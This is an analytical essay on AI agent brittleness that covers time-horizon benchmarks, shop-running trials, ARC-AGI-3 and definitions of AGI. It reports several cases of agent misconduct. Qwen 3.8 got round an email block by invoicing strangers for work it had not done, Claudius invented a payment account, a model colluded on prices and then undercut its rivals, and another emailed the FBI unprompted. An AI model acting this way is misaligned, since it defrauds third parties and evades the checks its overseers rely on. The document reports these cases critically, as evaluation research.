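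The gap between OpenAI's and METR's results looks smaller at a 50% success rate, and it may partly reflect whose time each organisation measures. OpenAI's agents finish about half of the tasks estimated to take two to four hours, while METR's newest figure, if it refers to the usual 50% rate, is about 40 hours. But METR times people who are new to the code, and its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours might therefore take an insider between two and eight. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their own projects, this could explain most of the difference. The contractor figures come from only a few tasks, so they suggest a possible explanation but don't justify adjusting either organisation's results.

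The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs checking on a model's training, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference (running a finished model). According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop".

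### Why checkable work goes better

Some enormous jobs have gone very well. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from about 535,000 lines of the programming language Zig to Rust. The move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

One programmer would surely have needed more than a year. Ord's formula doesn't apply here, because a port isn't a single task in METR's sense. For a single 2,000-hour task, the formula would give an agent with a half-life of 40 hours about a one in a million billion chance of success. But much of the work in a port divides into pieces, and METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The engineer could also step in. Above all, the old program shows what the new one should do. If a test that used to pass now fails, the failure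 shows that the agent has made a mistake and roughly where. In the recovery formula, $r$ is close to 1 for any mistake the tests can detect.

Training may add a further advantage. After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and a reward marks the good attempts. In its simplest form, the change to the model's parameters follows

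$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the task, $y$ is an attempt, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and $R(y)$ is the reward. If $R$ is 1 when the code passes its tests and 0 when it doesn't, each update makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. A computer can run the tests millions of times at little cost. No such program can say whether a research direction is promising, and the answer may take years to arrive. Even for an AI-run business, it can take months to learn whether a decision was a good one.

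This would explain why models are so much better at programming and mathematics than at designing research. One of the time-horizon paper's main researchers, writing for METR, points out that developers can train a model on anything a program can grade. A benchmark with automatic marking therefore consists of the kind of task models practise most, and will tend to overstate how well they do elsewhere. Models improved at similar rates on the tidier and messier halves of METR's tasks, but this does not count against the point, because a program marked both halves.

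This explanation can't be complete, however. A program can easily check whether an agent has filled in a form on a screen, yet METR found in follow-up work that time horizons for such visual tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models of the time were bad at reading the screen. Much of OpenAI's inference code should also be easy to test, since it must give the right output quickly, but the agents still failed three quarters of the complex tasks. The success rate on work that OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents also doubled in seven months, though much of that work presumably wasn't marked automatically. Either some of the skill learned on automatically marked tasks carries over to other work, or developers have found ways to train on untidier tasks.

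Nobody seems to have separated the benefit of training on checkable tasks from the benefit of having a check available during the work. An experiment could give agents the same programming jobs with the tests either visible or hidden until the end. If hiding the tests removed most of the agents' advantage on checkable tasks, the agents would depend on constant correction. If the advantage remained, training would be the better explanation. The difference matters because a firm can add checks itself, for instance by having its payment system compare each payment with the corrected invoices, but it has to wait for a developer to train a better model.

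Developers can also train agents on tasks that ordinary tests can't grade by having a second model grade the work against written criteria, as in ShellBench. The quality of the grading then limits what the agent can learn. The ShellBench judge sometimes failed work that people would have passed. An agent trained on such grades would get better at satisfying the judge, which would mean learning some of the judge's mistakes as well as how to do the task.

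## Shops, unfamiliar games and robots

Shops, unfamiliar games and robots all require an agent to learn as it goes. An agent that runs a shop, for example, has to find out what people will pay for a drink by setting a price and waiting, and its instructions don't identify which suppliers will cheat. It has no equivalent of the old program that an agent can check its work against when moving a program into a new programming language. An agent learning as it goes can fail by exploring too little, forgetting what it has found out, or holding on to a mistaken belief. An agent controlling a robot may also lack physical skill.

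### Anthropic's office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout, according to Anthropic. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and had to avoid bankruptcy. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on the office's Slack, according to Willison, in *Project Vend*.

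Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping AI, lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value. Particle's *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* reports that it also repeatedly mispriced goods, made up a Venmo account, and insisted on 1 April that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer.

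A beginner might also set some prices badly, since shopkeepers learn partly from such mistakes. But learning requires them to stop doing what loses money, and Claudius was poor at that. The made-up account is a different kind of error, which a shopkeeper should be able to avoid without any experience with customers.

The next phase, which Anthropic reported in late 2025, went much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent now had software for keeping track of customers and could see its stock. According to AllMind's *Project Vend*, it also worked with two other agents, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, and Clothius, which made merchandise. CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two*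 reports that discounts fell by roughly 80% after Seymour Cash joined.

Anthropic changed both the models and the tools at the same time, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A stock list clearly helps with remembering. The drop in discounts suggests that a second agent can restrain a shopkeeper that is too eager to please, though it doesn't show that the shopkeeper had learned. The Decoder reports that the agent remained too friendly, easy to manipulate and prone to legal errors. There was no human shopkeeper for comparison, and one might also have struggled with customers who worked for an AI company and liked to test the shop's limits.

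### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs had already built a simulated vending business called Vending-Bench. In early runs, models could handle individual tasks but lost track of what they were doing over thousands of steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook falling profits for cybercrime and emailed the FBI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*.

The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, while sales vary with the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods after a deal. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the model's context holds only about 69,000 tokens and the harness trims the rest,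 so the agent has to write down anything it will need months later. The score is the final bank balance, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports the average over five runs.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The best models could keep a business going for a simulated year, which earlier ones often couldn't, but they earned only about an eighth of that. Most of the shortfall presumably comes from weak exploration and analysis, such as failing to search for a cheaper supplier, rather than from complete breakdowns. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 knowing how the simulation works, so it doesn't show how much a person who had to discover this would earn.

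In another version, several agents compete on the same street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Such collusion is a worry about how agents behave rather than a sign of brittleness, because the models understood the market well enough to try to fix prices.

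Researchers can run the same simulated year five times and compare models fairly, which they can't do with a real shop. But simulated customers mainly respond to prices and seasons. They don't invent reasons why they deserve a discount, which is how real customers defeated Claudius. The real shop was easier in one way, because people could step in. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that agents running its real machines could pay its staff to help with ordering and restocking.

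### New businesses with real money

Forgetting is also expensive outside the simulation. In April 2026, Andon Labs gave a Gemini agent called Mona $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm with human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu required. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, and Mona had spent more than $16,000. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that old orders had dropped out of the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once, leaving it without information about what it had already bought. If so, an ordinary list of past orders should prevent much of the waste. Part of the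 loss was start-up costs, which any new café has.

The newest models have done no better at making a profit. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a browser and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra sold nothing but came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business.

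Fable 5.2 made $698 in sales and lost an average of $203 per business, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026). One business listed in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. These figures are weak evidence of incompetence. Few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours without contacting anyone first, and no people took part for comparison. Ranking agents by profit over such a short time also rewards them for doing nothing, although trying several products and losing a little on each may be the better way to learn what sells.

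Some other agents behaved in ways that can't be excused by the shortness of the trial. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. Muse slept for over 40 hours. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, it switched to invoicing strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. Qwen wasn't stuck repeating a failed action, but it treated the block as an obstacle to get round when it should have treated it as a warning.

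### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a cleaner test of learning because every player meets the same games for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, and the games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so the player has to experiment. In an early level, the player might learn that a key press moves a block, and a later level might combine this with something else the player has worked out.

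The score depends on how many actions the player needs, including those spent exploring. If a typical successful human tester finished level $l$ in $h_l$ actions and the AI needed $a_l$, the level's score is

$$S_l=\left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking does not count as an action. Later levels carry more weight, so the score for a game is

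$$E=\frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l},$$

with zero for any level the agent doesn't finish. Suppose an agent completes three of five levels, using twice the human number of actions on each. Its score is $(1+2+3)\times 0.25/15$, or 10%.

When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two testers finished each one. It tested members of the public in San Francisco, usually about ten per game, and gave them the same information as the models. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the results for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. Success ranged from all ten players on one game to 2 of 14 on another. Some people probably gave up on games too soon, since they earned $5 for each one they solved and had 90 minutes for as many as they could manage. But the human baseline for each level comes only from players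 who finished it, so the average tester would score well below 100%.

### From half a per cent to 100%

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on games the foundation keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one test the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The model cost roughly $340 per game, compared with about $13 per human attempt.

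However, the leading models' scores depend heavily on what the harness keeps between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives each model's best score in per cent. The newer results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and ARC Prize's *Results*.

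| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

These models' main remaining weakness is remembering. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% in the standard harness, so longer thinking at each move can't explain the gap. The model could explore and draw the right conclusions, but it was worse at deciding what to write down.

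Cheaper models still lag behind on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% in October on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of inferring rules from worked examples, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Evidently, a model that is good at finding rules in examples chosen by someone else can't necessarily discover them by experiment.

### How much help is fair

The foundation at first allowed no special harness in its official results because it held that a truly general system would not need one. It had seen how much a score can depend on the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, but in another game it scored 0.0% both ways. Researchers had built the harness with a few public games in mind, and its benefits did not carry over reliably to the rest.

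Critics thought the ban went too far. In the forum post *momom2's shortform*, momom2 compared it to forbidding a model to reason step by step, and predicted that models would soon learn to build such aids themselves. OpenAI made a narrower complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it kept its reasoning and condensed its older context. The Decoder gives the new score as 38.3%. Chollet replied that general settings are fair if a company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. The foundation now publishes scores from both harnesses.

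The adapter seems to be the fairer comparison with people. Human players can remember why they tried a move ten turns ago without writing it down, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no human tester had. The foundation's objection is stronger against systems that researchers build around a model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% with an elaborate agent system, but the 100% was on the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study in advance. The foundation's own demonstration on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, built with as much human help as possible, scored 95.3% on those games, whereas an adapted version of OpenClaw scored 5.2%.

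The foundation suspects that models had been trained on a great deal of ARC-like material before they did well on its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colours for ARC's numbered cells although the prompt had not mentioned colours. Similar training could explain part of the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, but the private games differ considerably from the public ones, so memorising the public games would not have been enough to reach 100%.

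### Seeing the game and discovering its rules

A low score on ARC-AGI-3 may also reflect trouble reading the screen. People see a picture, while models often receive the grid as thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, largely determines the scores. The foundation disagrees, and cites the 97.1% result as proof that models can read the frames. The result doesn't fully support that claim, because the Duke harness let the model analyse the frames with its own programs, which may have handled some of the perception.

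In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games from images into short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro then finished every level in about as many steps as people. It had scored 0.40% on the official test. The official games were harder, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough that perception is probably part of the problem.

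Their own benchmark has 70 text games with odder rules, such as lilies growing only on the graves of roses. Many include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their limited steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games without the rules and 69 when given the rules but no advice on strategy. It could evidently plan and remember well enough to win nearly every game, so its weakness was finding the rules, which requires running good experiments and dropping wrong theories. Claude Opus 5 won 50.

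For each game, at least one person won on their first attempt with the same information as the models. But the players were mostly people who enjoy puzzles, some played for more than an hour, and the study gives no average success rate. So a model's failure on one of the harder games is not good evidence of brittleness.

Better harnesses did not help on the hardest 20 games. One system built around Opus 5 had scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but on these it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. This supports the foundation's suspicion that such systems don't make a model better at discovery in general. The researchers ran most games only once, and their tests ended in August, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

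### A world that is noisy and keeps changing

ARC-AGI-3's rules stay the same throughout a game, and its screen is always accurate. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) made a game without these guarantees. The agent must collect three pieces of a key and open a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees may be wrong. Moves sometimes fail. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another spot. The agent can use energy to see farther or to reveal a hidden cell. Some cells also follow an undisclosed rule. Touching one may produce a piece of the key if the agent has plenty of energy, or a new hazard if it doesn't.

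Each model played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2 won 48% on the smallest grid, 40% on the middle one and 26% on the largest. Gemini 3 Pro won 50%, 28% and 38%, while Qwen3, running without reasoning, won one of its 150 games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute the failures to agents that settled early on a theory about the hidden rules, gathered too much or too little information, or did not adjust after a change. Qwen3 explored poorly, wasting much of its energy at the start by touching things before it had looked around. The others looked before moving, so their main difficulty was probably updating their beliefs.

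Even a perfect player would sometimes lose, because by default the map shows only two of the three pieces, and the third has to come from a hidden cell or from a cell that yields a piece only half the time. No people played, and the paper doesn't calculate the best possible score, so 48% could be poor or quite respectable. The main results also don't include a stable, noise-free version of the same games, so they don't show how many losses the disturbances caused.

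The tests of individual disturbances don't settle this, because they used only five games per setting. In some, more noise appeared to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every time when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the map that way, but with so few games this could easily be luck. The study also tested whether agents notice a change in their own abilities, such as a higher chance that a move will fail, but the change came only at step 100. GPT-5.2's successful games lasted 35 to 85 steps on average, depending on the grid. Many of them must therefore have ended before the change.

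### Robots

Failures are harder to diagnose in robots because a body is involved. Many current systems therefore use a language model to decide what to do next, such as going to the kitchen, and a separate model to turn the decision into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model's part, with household jobs such as finding and delivering butter. The small wheeled robot used in the tests could carry out simple commands, so the language model did not need to control the motors.

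The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The tasks required no fine motor control from the model, so clumsy movement can't explain the gap, though people also start with a lifetime of experience moving around buildings. DIGITIMES describes robots that misjudged the terrain and fell down stairs, and models that failed to recognise that the robot had wheels. A robot could fall because the model didn't recognise the stairs in a photograph, or because it recognised them but planned badly and drove on. Failing to recognise the wheels is an error about the robot's own body, which looking at the room more carefully wouldn't correct. The six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are now more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

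A language model can help people use a robot without being able to operate one itself. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees who were not robotics experts to perform tasks with a robot dog. The team with Claude Opus 4.1 got more done, and faster, than the team that had only the internet, but the model could not do the tasks alone, according to *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a report on a follow-up. The employees could watch the dog, notice when it went the wrong way and tell Claude what had happened.

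Researchers could test how much of the difficulty is visual by giving the model a written description of the room, much as Battleday and colleagues converted ARC's pictures into text. If a model given the description "there are stairs two metres ahead, and you have wheels" still drives over the edge, better cameras won't fix that failure.

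## What definitions of general intelligence ask of a system

A model that drove a robot over a stair edge it had just read about would fail at something most people find easy. Whether this would count against its general intelligence depends on what the term means. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 paper about systems able to do almost any work that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later of Google DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Researchers have since proposed more exact definitions, which differ on whether a system must handle messy input and whether it must act as well as answer questions.

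### Rewards in every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the most abstract definition. It starts from the idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it guesses correctly. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

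The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ contains every environment that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The formula averages the agent's expected reward over all environments in $E$ and gives simpler ones more weight, with each extra bit of $K(\mu)$ halving the weight.

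Some weighting is necessary because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The same two agents could rank differently under different weights.

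Interaction is part of this definition. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable player if the rules changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

The measure treats a messy version of a task as another environment with a longer program. If the clutter takes ten extra bits to describe, the messy version counts for 1/1,024 as much as the clean one. But ten bits can describe 1,024 different kinds of clutter, so the messy versions together may carry considerable weight. This hardly matters for an office agent, because even the clean Marlow Print question involves English, money and calendars, which take a very long program to generate. Nearly all the weight lies on far simpler environments, so an agent could have a very high score and still pay the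 wrong invoice.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score, but suspected that the human brain might be too specialised for its own senses to score very highly. The formula is still used as an ideal, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes progress in AI as an increase in this hypothetical score.

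### Learning new skills from little experience

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. A person who plays chess well had to learn it, and the ability to learn it would also help with other tasks. A developer can give a program the same skill through built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, without giving it that broader ability. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are. If two models start with the same knowledge, and one needs a million practice invoices to become a reliable bookkeeper while the other needs ten, the second is more intelligent by this definition, even if they end up equally accurate.

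Chollet also separates three degrees of generalisation. Robustness is the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind, including the disturbances a developer expects. Flexibility is the ability to handle situations the developer could not have foreseen within a broad area, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Generality, the highest degree, extends to entirely new tasks across the range of human experience.

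Coping with typos requires only robustness, the lowest degree of generalization, and a developer can train a model to do it. An agent that pays the wrong invoice because two records conflict in an unexpected way lacks flexibility, which is more serious. But if a developer trains a model on thousands of folders with conflicting invoices, success on the next such folder shows only robustness.

The definition doesn't strictly require interaction, and the first two ARC tests were fixed puzzles. Still, scores on fixed and interactive tests can differ widely. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both fixed tests, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, but at first under 10% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, where the best models have since reached 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may be too narrow, because a benchmark built around one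 class of puzzle may measure skill at those puzzles. It also finds some performance-based definitions so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

### Google DeepMind's comparisons with people

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a performance-based scale, Levels of AGI, in 2023. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, an Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert the 90th and a Virtuoso the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scale rates narrow systems separately from general ones. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), for example, lists Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso in its version of the scale.

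Handling messy requests matters on this scale because Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask a person for clarification as a prerequisite for generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). In their view, physical skills make a system more general but aren't necessary. They also want tests to have ecological validity, meaning that the tasks should resemble what people do, which favours working with a cluttered folder over answering a tidy exam question.

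They rated the leading language models of the time as Emerging AGI and found no Competent AGI in use, as Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires*. No newer official rating seems to exist. Critics have also objected to the sharp line between narrow and general systems. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed five degrees of generality instead, based on how wide a range of tasks a system has mastered.

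The newer DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues, published in March 2026, is the clearest about brittleness. It divides human cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention and learning
- memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others

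Burnell and colleagues treat the way models split text into tokens as a flawed form of perception, and cite brittleness to altered text as evidence. They write that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They include ignoring distractions under attention, and operating a computer and using tools under generation. Their framework therefore requires robustness and interaction, but not necessarily a body. If a system lags behind people in even one faculty, it doesn't match the generality of human intelligence.

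The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, a lower bar than the skilled adults in the 2023 scale. They would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. The framework assesses the whole system, including any built-in tools, so a better harness could make the same model count as more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent. They have published profiles only for hypothetical systems. Legg, a co-author, had proposed a sum over all computable environments as the standard in his 2007 formula, but this framework uses human performance instead.

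### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of how human abilities are related, with each worth up to 10 percentage points. The table shows the paper's scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

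| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Robustness hardly affects the total score in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing, yet typos lowered its Brittlebench score by 9.3 points, though half the words could be altered and the model used minimal reasoning. The results are compatible because the reading tests measure whether a model can find typos, while Brittlebench measures whether it can solve a problem despite them. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend rephrasing questions, but only to catch models that have trained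 on the test.

The definition also gives little weight to action. It excludes motor skills by design, and tool use is not one of its ten abilities. One test involves a card game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from feedback, but it is worth only one point, which GPT-5 did not earn.

The zero for storing memories is more relevant to real work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this weakness by giving models very long prompts, so that a model can reread what it can't remember. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say these create a brittle illusion of generality. The Stockholm café agent may have reordered stock because its old orders had dropped out of the prompt, which would be a good example of this brittleness. Hendrycks and colleagues advise reporting all ten scores because a system could score 90% overall and still have no long-term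 memory, which they call a form of "amnesia".

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. Their website for the scheme still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and there seem to be no published scores for later models. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" in a statistical sense, for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this pattern in language models. A single factor explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish a decline. The pattern is also measured across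 a group of models, so it can't show whether any one of them is general.

### Almost all human tasks

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, using a simpler working definition. A generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They don't require the system to set its own goals or have a body, so one that only answers questions could qualify. Daniel Story, a Daily Nous reader, saw a tension here, because some human cognitive tasks involve moving about.

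"Almost all" allows some failures, and Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. The definition also does not specify what counts as one task. A model that can answer the clean Marlow Print question might get credit for paying an invoice if that is a single task, but the same model could fail thousands of tasks if every combination of old records, duplicate invoices and time-outs is counted separately.

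A stricter definition requires AGI to perform every task at the level of a human expert, which avoids the argument about "almost". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this definition makes sense even if a system's abilities are very uneven. But it is a poor measure of progress, because a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on the other 20%.

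### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system is general in the abstract. Anyone who calls a system general has to specify the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance, and how much time, computing power and other resources the system may use. Without these, Majumdar says, the claim is undefined rather than false. One measure of generality is then

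$$G_\mu(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big],$$

which is the average performance $\Pi$ of an agent $A$ with resources $B$ on tasks $\tau$ drawn from the mix $\mu$.

Take an invented model, Larch, that solves 95% of clean written problems across many subjects. Typos reduce this to 92%. It completes only 60% of everyday errands, such as paying a supplier or choosing a restaurant from a folder of old emails, which is close to GPT-6 Astra's result on ShellBench. Suppose that a system needs an average of 90% to count as general. Larch passes on clean problems and on those with typos, but fails on errands. If a share $q$ of its tasks are errands and the rest are clean problems, it passes when

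$$0.95(1-q)+0.60q\ge 0.90,$$

or when errands make up no more than one task in seven. A researcher who mostly asks written questions and an office manager who mostly delegates errands could disagree about whether Larch is general without disagreeing about anything it does.

Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, if the change adds tasks on which the system performs much worse. But if the measure is an average of scores from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can lower it by at most one percentage point, so only a system already close to the threshold would lose its status. Moving from exam questions to office errands is a large change, so the theorem isn't needed to explain why a score might fall.

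Averages can also hide where the failures are. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two systems can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. It proposes measuring generality by how tightly a model's successes cluster on a scale of difficulty. But this measure alone can't tell those two systems apart, since a model that solves exactly the easier half of the scale and one that solves exactly the harder half have equally clustered successes. Plotting success against difficulty across the whole scale shows the difference.

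*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a harsher standard that scores a system in each area by its worst result on any set of tests and limits how far its score may drop when the tests change slightly. If written problems and errands both counted as tests of reasoning, Larch's reasoning score would be 60%, no matter how good it was at mathematics.

### Verdicts on Larch

| Definition | Requires robustness to messy input? | Requires interaction? | Is Larch generally intelligent? |
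|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Only as part of the range of environments | Yes | Nobody can calculate it |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Yes, especially to the unforeseen | Not necessarily | Unknown without its training history |
| Levels of AGI | Partly, through asking for clarification | Not physical interaction | At least Emerging; higher levels depend on how skilled adults do |
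| DeepMind's ten faculties | Yes | Yes, through computers and tools | No, if people do better in any faculty |
| Ten-part score | Hardly | Hardly | Unknown without tests of memory, sight and hearing |
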